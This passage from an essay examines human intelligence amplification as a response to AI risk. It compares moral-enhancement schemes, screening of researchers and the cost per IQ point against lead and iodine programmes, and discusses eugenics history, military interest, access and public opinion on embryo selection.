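| Both together | Research funders, then users or parents | Two methods that arrive at about the same time |
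| Cognitive gains on condition of moral ones | A regulator sets the terms and adults accept or refuse | A lasting moral enhancer, and control over the supply of the cognitive one |
| Only altruistic people, slowly | The government or institution that runs the project | A way to recognise altruism, and a gradual method |

#### Moral improvement first

Improving morality and rationality alongside intelligence would be the safest option if it worked, but it is also the option that depends most on things nobody has. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) describes a circular problem. If people are as morally deficient as the argument for enhancement assumes, they will write defective rules for the programme, but enhancing people before there are rules would be reckless. The problem is not completely circular, since imperfect people have often written laws that later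 restrained them. But a compulsory programme in every country would need the same international agreement as a treaty on AI, and it would be much harder to persuade voters to accept it.

#### Both together

Persson and Savulescu prefer this option, which also requires the least from governments. Funders could support work on moral motivation alongside work on intelligence. If geneticists learned to predict traits such as kindness, parents who used reprogenetics could also choose embryos partly for those traits, though this would mean a smaller gain in IQ. Benson-Tilsen sees value in giving people tools to influence such traits in themselves, but worries about coercion. A government that could choose its citizens' temperament might select for obedience rather than kindness.

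Training in judgement is the only part of this option that is ready to use. Schools could teach forecasting to amplified children, and laboratories could teach it to their staff, without waiting for a drug to be developed.

#### Cognitive gains on condition of moral ones

*Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Gordon and Ragonese, 2022) proposes a two-stage plan. Regulators would first allow strong cognitive enhancement only for scientists working on moral enhancers, after psychological screening. Once these scientists found a safe and effective moral enhancer, anyone could take it, and those who did could also have cognitive enhancement. The plan responds to Fenton's dilemma by using cognitive enhancement to find moral enhancers.

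Gordon and Ragonese accept that a few dangerous scientists might pass the screening and that the cognitive enhancer might leak to the public, but they think both risks are smaller than the risk of never developing a moral enhancer. Their screening is meant to exclude the very rare people who want mass destruction. It would not exclude a well-meaning scientist who later left to build AI, and a small group of amplified researchers would be an obvious target for recruiters.

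The condition would also be hard to enforce. A person could take a moral drug to qualify and stop once they had the implant. If the moral enhancer had to be permanent, fewer people would accept it, and those who refused might look for the cognitive enhancer on the black market. The condition suits reprogenetics poorly because the child who gains the intelligence cannot consent to it. Attaching the condition only to free or subsidised treatment would avoid some of the conflict but let rich people opt out.

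#### Only altruistic people, slowly

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to slowly amplify a team's intelligence does not need a moral enhancer, because it starts with people who are already good. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that even such a team would have principal–agent problems, which arise when the people doing a job have different interests from the people they do it for.

Screening alone would not be enough. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 would seize power given the chance, and that a test rejects 90% of those people and 10% of everyone else. About 1 in 890 of the candidates who passed would still seize power. A team of 100 drawn from them would have roughly an 11% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 63% without the test. The chance of including at least three would be about 1 in 5,000, so requiring three members to act together to launch a superintelligence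 would greatly reduce the risk.

That last figure assumes that the team's members go wrong independently. People who work together for years, and who are all much smarter than anyone outside, could talk one another into the same mistake. The institution would therefore need outsiders who could follow the team's reasoning at least roughly and stop the work. Slow amplification would help because the gap between the team and its overseers would grow gradually, and colleagues would have time to notice a change in someone's values.

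Altruism is also hard to test for. People's statements about ethics are weak evidence of it, as the study of ethics professors showed. Personal sacrifice, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, might be a better sign, but even that shows only how someone behaved before amplification.

Nobody can tell whether an embryo will become an altruistic adult, but this plan could still work with reprogenetics if thousands of children were amplified through an ordinary, open programme and the institution picked its team from among them as adults. Although this would take at least two decades, the candidates would by then have a record of how they had behaved with their amplified intelligence, so the selectors would not have to guess how amplification had changed them.

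## Costs and benefits beyond AI risk

Most people who would use amplification have reasons unrelated to AI. Patients want to speak or move again, parents want healthy and capable children, and armies want better soldiers. These groups will pay for much of the research, so they will probably have more influence than AI safety researchers over which methods are developed and who gets them.

### What a point of IQ is worth

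The surest benefits are for people who are ill. An implant has already let a man with ALS talk with his family, and gene editing has repaired a brain disease mutation in mice. Most research in this area aims at health, according to *Technological Approaches to Human Performance Enhancement* (Blumenthal, Hottes and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Defense Department. These benefits don't depend on making healthy people smarter, so they support doing the research but not using it on healthy people.

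Economists usually value cognitive ability in healthy people by what it adds to their pay. Grosse and Zhou (2021), in *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, multiply the percentage rise in earnings per IQ point by average lifetime earnings, discounting future income at 3% a year. Published estimates of that rise run from 0.5% to 2.5%. They use 1.4%, from a study that controlled for family background and behaviour, so each point is worth $10,600–13,100 over an American's lifetime. Higher childhood IQ scores are also associated with lower death rates from middle age on, though education and income seem to explain much of the link.

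On these figures, the 5.7 points expected from choosing the best of ten embryos would be worth roughly $60,000–75,000, and the 2.5 points that the twin data imply would be worth $27,000–33,000. A couple already going through IVF could therefore pay $10,000 for testing and expect the benefit to their child to exceed the cost.

Multiplying the same figures by 50 points would be unreliable because it assumes that every point adds the same percentage to earnings. Grosse and Zhou find mixed evidence for that assumption, and the test behind many of the American estimates barely distinguishes between very able people. Pay also understates a scientist's value to everyone else, since it leaves out most of the value of a discovery. It overstates an applicant's value to others when someone else would have done the job nearly as well. If everybody became smarter, the discoveries would remain, but the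 advantages over other applicants would largely cancel out.

### Lead and iodine

Protecting children's brains from damage is far cheaper than enhancing them. In eastern India, some traders polish turmeric roots with lead chromate, a yellow pigment that brightens the spice and hides insect damage. Forsyth, Sinha and colleagues (*Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration*, 2026) tested 503 samples from 34 cities and found that 30% exceeded India's legal limit for lead. They estimate that ending the practice in the state of Bihar would raise the average child's IQ by 0.3 to 2.3 points, a total of 0.9 million to 6 million points across each year's births.

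Bangladesh, which has slightly more people than Bihar, spent less than $1 million on a campaign against the same practice in 2019. Within months, the share of turmeric containing lead fell by 90%, and it stayed low for several years. If Bihar could achieve the same result for the same money, each IQ point gained would cost at most about $1, counting only one year's births.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* claimed a similar price, under $1 per IQ point, for the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that persuades governments to ban lead paint. LEEP's analysis gives no figure for IQ, but the charity expects 13 of its programmes to cost about $4 million and to keep 46.6 million children from growing up with lead paint by 2100, which is about 9 cents per child. The commenter would be right if this saved each child from losing a tenth of an IQ point. Most of those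 children aren't born yet, and LEEP says its model is mostly a prediction.

Iodine deficiency in the womb and in infancy harms the brain, and adding iodine to salt prevents the deficiency. *Estimating the Health and Economic Benefits of Universal Salt Iodization Programs* (Gorstein, Bagriansky and colleagues, 2020) calculates that iodised salt spares 20.5 million newborns a year from deficiency. That number is probably too high, because the scenario without iodised salt has 174 million births and the scenario with it has 136 million. Using 136 million births in both lowers the estimate to about 15 million. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* puts the average loss from deficiency at 7.4 IQ points, though many of the trials behind that figure were small. Iodising salt costs about 6 cents per person per year, according to *Salt Reduction and Iodine Fortification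 Policies Are Compatible*.

The table compares these with the genetic methods. The last row uses Benson-Tilsen's very rough guess at the cost of a method that nobody has made work.

| Method | Cost | IQ points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending lead in Bihar's turmeric | Under $1 million, as in Bangladesh | 0.9–6 million per year of births | About $1 or less |
| Iodised salt worldwide | About $430 million a year | About 110 million a year | About $4 |
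| Testing ten embryos | About $10,000, plus IVF | 2.5–5.7 | $1,750–4,000 |
| Repeated selection in cells | About $100,000 | 22–50 | $2,000–4,500 |

Both genetic methods would still cost less per IQ point than the $10,600–13,100 that a point is worth to an American. But a donor who only wanted to raise intelligence worldwide would spend the money on reducing lead exposure.

#### Why protection does not raise the top

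Removing lead from the environment only gives people back the ability they would otherwise have had. It does nothing for someone who grew up without lead and, as Benson-Tilsen points out, it can be done only once. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction* reports that the share of Flemish adolescents with more than 20 micrograms of lead per litre of blood fell from 57% in 2003–2004 to 2.5% in 2013–2014. Lead lowered the average adolescent's IQ by 0.94 points in the first survey but by only 0.15 points five years later, so there is almost nothing left to gain there.

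Protecting children from lead also increases the number of very able people. If IQs in Bihar followed an ideal bell curve centred on 100, a gain of 2.3 points would raise the number of children born there each year with IQs above 145 from about 3,600 to about 6,000. The real average is probably lower, which would shrink both numbers. Even so, spending $5 million on testing embryos for 500 couples would add only one or two such children. Lead removal therefore does better than weak amplification even at producing geniuses. But it can't produce anyone beyond the present range of intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs such people.

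Another commenter on *New cause area* suspected that the world lacks people to carry out existing ideas more than it lacks new ideas, and so needs higher average intelligence everywhere. Benson-Tilsen supposed that it lacks both. The turmeric study fits the commenter's view fairly well. India already limits lead in turmeric, but its food inspectors are understaffed, wait nearly two weeks for laboratory results, and prioritize problems that make people ill immediately.

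### Risks to the people it changes

A healthy volunteer has much more to lose from a brain operation than a paralysed patient does. Genetic methods put the risk on someone who hasn't been born. They can have side effects on other traits, and Blumenthal and colleagues warn that gene editing can also change DNA in unintended places. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects that at least one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood without serious problems before anyone tried larger changes. The participant guessed that a gain of 20 to 30 points would take about 50 years, but called this a wild guess.

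The children can't consent either. Parents already make many decisions that shape a child for life, but a commenter on *New cause area* points out that people who dislike their own traits can now blame only chance. An enhanced child could blame particular people, and so could a child whose parents declined enhancement when everyone else's chose it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is a real drawback but would accept it for his own children. He also objects that the same argument applies to any new advantage that parents could give or withhold. His objection seems fair for advantages that a child can give up, such as music lessons, but a genome is permanent.

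The commenter suggests also working on methods for adults, who can choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agrees that such methods are worth researching but finds them speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases dangerous.

The early gains would go mostly to children who already have good prospects, because few families can afford IVF and a $10,000 test, and the scores work best for people with European ancestry. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo-screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Parents who feel that pressure may buy a test they distrust.

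### The history of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and went on to murder disabled patients and whole peoples it considered inferior.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that reopening the subject harms the movement whatever a particular author intends, because it damages the credibility of members who work on health in poor countries and drives away people from groups that suffered under these ideas. Another critic told Benson-Tilsen that he would not control how people used the technology. In that critic's example, Bulgarians adopt genetic amplification, Romanians ban it, and the Bulgarians come to treat the Romanians as inferior.

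Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposes coercion, including paying some kinds of people to have children and others not to. He wants a liberal and diverse democracy to develop the technology first, with wide access, so that enhanced people don't form a separate class. He expects their abilities to overlap so much with everyone else's that no clear line would separate the two groups. This is plausible for gains of 5 IQ points, but he hopes for gains of 50, which would make the line much easier to see.

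Justifying amplification by its effect on AI risk creates another problem, because eugenicists also justified interfering in reproduction by its benefit to humanity. Benson-Tilsen recognizes this danger and calls for a "motivational firewall". He works on amplification because of the risk from AI, but he says that projects in the field should aim only to give parents choices that are good for their children. A careful researcher could follow that rule, but a government convinced that its survival depended on a generation of geniuses would have a strong reason to break it.

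### Armies, companies and a new elite

Blumenthal and colleagues found that the American and Chinese militaries were both investing in ways to enhance people, and that Russia was investing more selectively. They reviewed gene editing, AI that supports decisions, and wearable and implanted devices. Military planners hope for more strength and endurance, less need for sleep, and higher intelligence. In 2020, the researchers expected useful gene editing to be at least ten years away and implants that improve decisions to be more than five years away.

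A commenter on *New cause area* fears that dictatorships would impose competitive traits on their citizens and that democracies would then feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen answers that dictatorships could already compel people to use IVF and embryo testing, and as far as he knows none does. He admits that the temptation to do so would grow as the methods improved. He suggests international rules against forcing anyone to have children or to have a particular personality, and he would oppose any research on a genetic score for obedience.

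Implants would also give power to the companies that run them. Blumenthal and colleagues note that such connected devices mostly communicate with a central body, like a software provider. The provider would then see whatever the device records, and could change what the device does. Neuralink's first patient regained control of a cursor because the company rewrote its software. The same dependence would be worrying in a senior official or an AI researcher, whose implant might record their thoughts about secret work.

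Amplified people might themselves become the elite. A single billionaire could afford to develop a strong reprogenetic method if one participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is right in guessing that $200 million to $1 billion could produce one within five or ten years. Another participant suggests doing the work in a small, permissive country such as Singapore or Costa Rica.

Benson-Tilsen describes a danger in how others might treat a first cohort of a few hundred unusually intelligent children, who would not gain power through intelligence alone. Society might trust them too much, and they might persuade it to let them build AGI. People without amplification might lose faith that their own views matter and stop pressing for rules. His hope that brilliant critics could shame AI researchers into stopping relies on the same deference to intelligent people.

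### Open access or safety researchers only

The case for restricting amplification is that amplifying everyone also speeds up dangerous work. In the earlier invented example, dangerous AI needs 20 years of research and alignment needs 30. If amplification doubled the speed of alignment research alone, alignment would be finished in year 15, five years before dangerous AI.

Suppose, though, that AI companies get hold of the method in year L. They do L years of work at the old speed and the remaining 20 − L at double speed, so dangerous AI arrives in year

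L + (20 − L)/2 = 10 + L/2

This is later than year 15 only if L is more than 10, which means safety researchers would have to keep the method to themselves for over a decade while companies with far more money tried to copy it or hire them. Muehlhauser thought such secrecy would be very hard, and these numbers support his view. Restricting reprogenetics to safety researchers makes little sense, because the users are children who will choose their own careers.

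Benson-Tilsen also objects to restricting access on moral grounds. He doesn't think inventors must share a method as soon as it works, but he thinks a group that decided for itself who deserved to be smarter would cause a lot of conflict and justified anger. People have an even stronger claim to reprogenetics, because parents already use embryo screening to protect their children from disease. He therefore wants general access once the expensive early stage is over.

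In the 2013 debate, a commenter made the milder suggestion that organisations working on friendly AI could pay for the technology as a staff benefit. This would not exclude anyone, but AI companies could offer the same benefit and afford more of it.

### Public opinion and the law

Americans have long accepted genetic technology for disease much more readily than for intelligence. In Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018), a survey of 2,537 adults, 72% approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, 60% to reduce the risk of disease later in life, and 19% to make the baby more intelligent.

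People are more accepting of choosing between embryos. *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey of 1,467 Americans about testing embryos for heart disease, low intelligence and antisocial behaviour. More of them would test for disease, but over half would also test for the other traits. When participants had to choose an embryo, most of the difference disappeared. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), participants rejected embryos with a raised chance of low IQ about as often as those with a raised chance of heart disease.

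This is weak evidence of support for strong amplification. Rejecting a high risk of low intelligence is closer to reducing lead exposure than to producing geniuses, and people who do the first may still dislike the second. Opinions also shift easily. Medical Xpress (2024) describes two surveys in which approval of embryo screening was 28 percentage points lower when people first read a list of concerns, such as unequal access, inaccurate predictions and pressure to take part.

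Most countries regulate embryo testing by separating medical traits from non-medical ones, according to NUS Medicine's *Embryo screening choices reveal a gap between attitudes and actions* (2026). In the United States, companies already sell tests for both.

The legal distinction works better for single-gene diseases than for intelligence. A score that predicts low intelligence also ranks every other embryo, so a country that allowed clinics to screen out intellectual disability with such a score would have to forbid them to report the other embryos' scores. Parents who wanted the full ranking could take their embryos' data to a company abroad.
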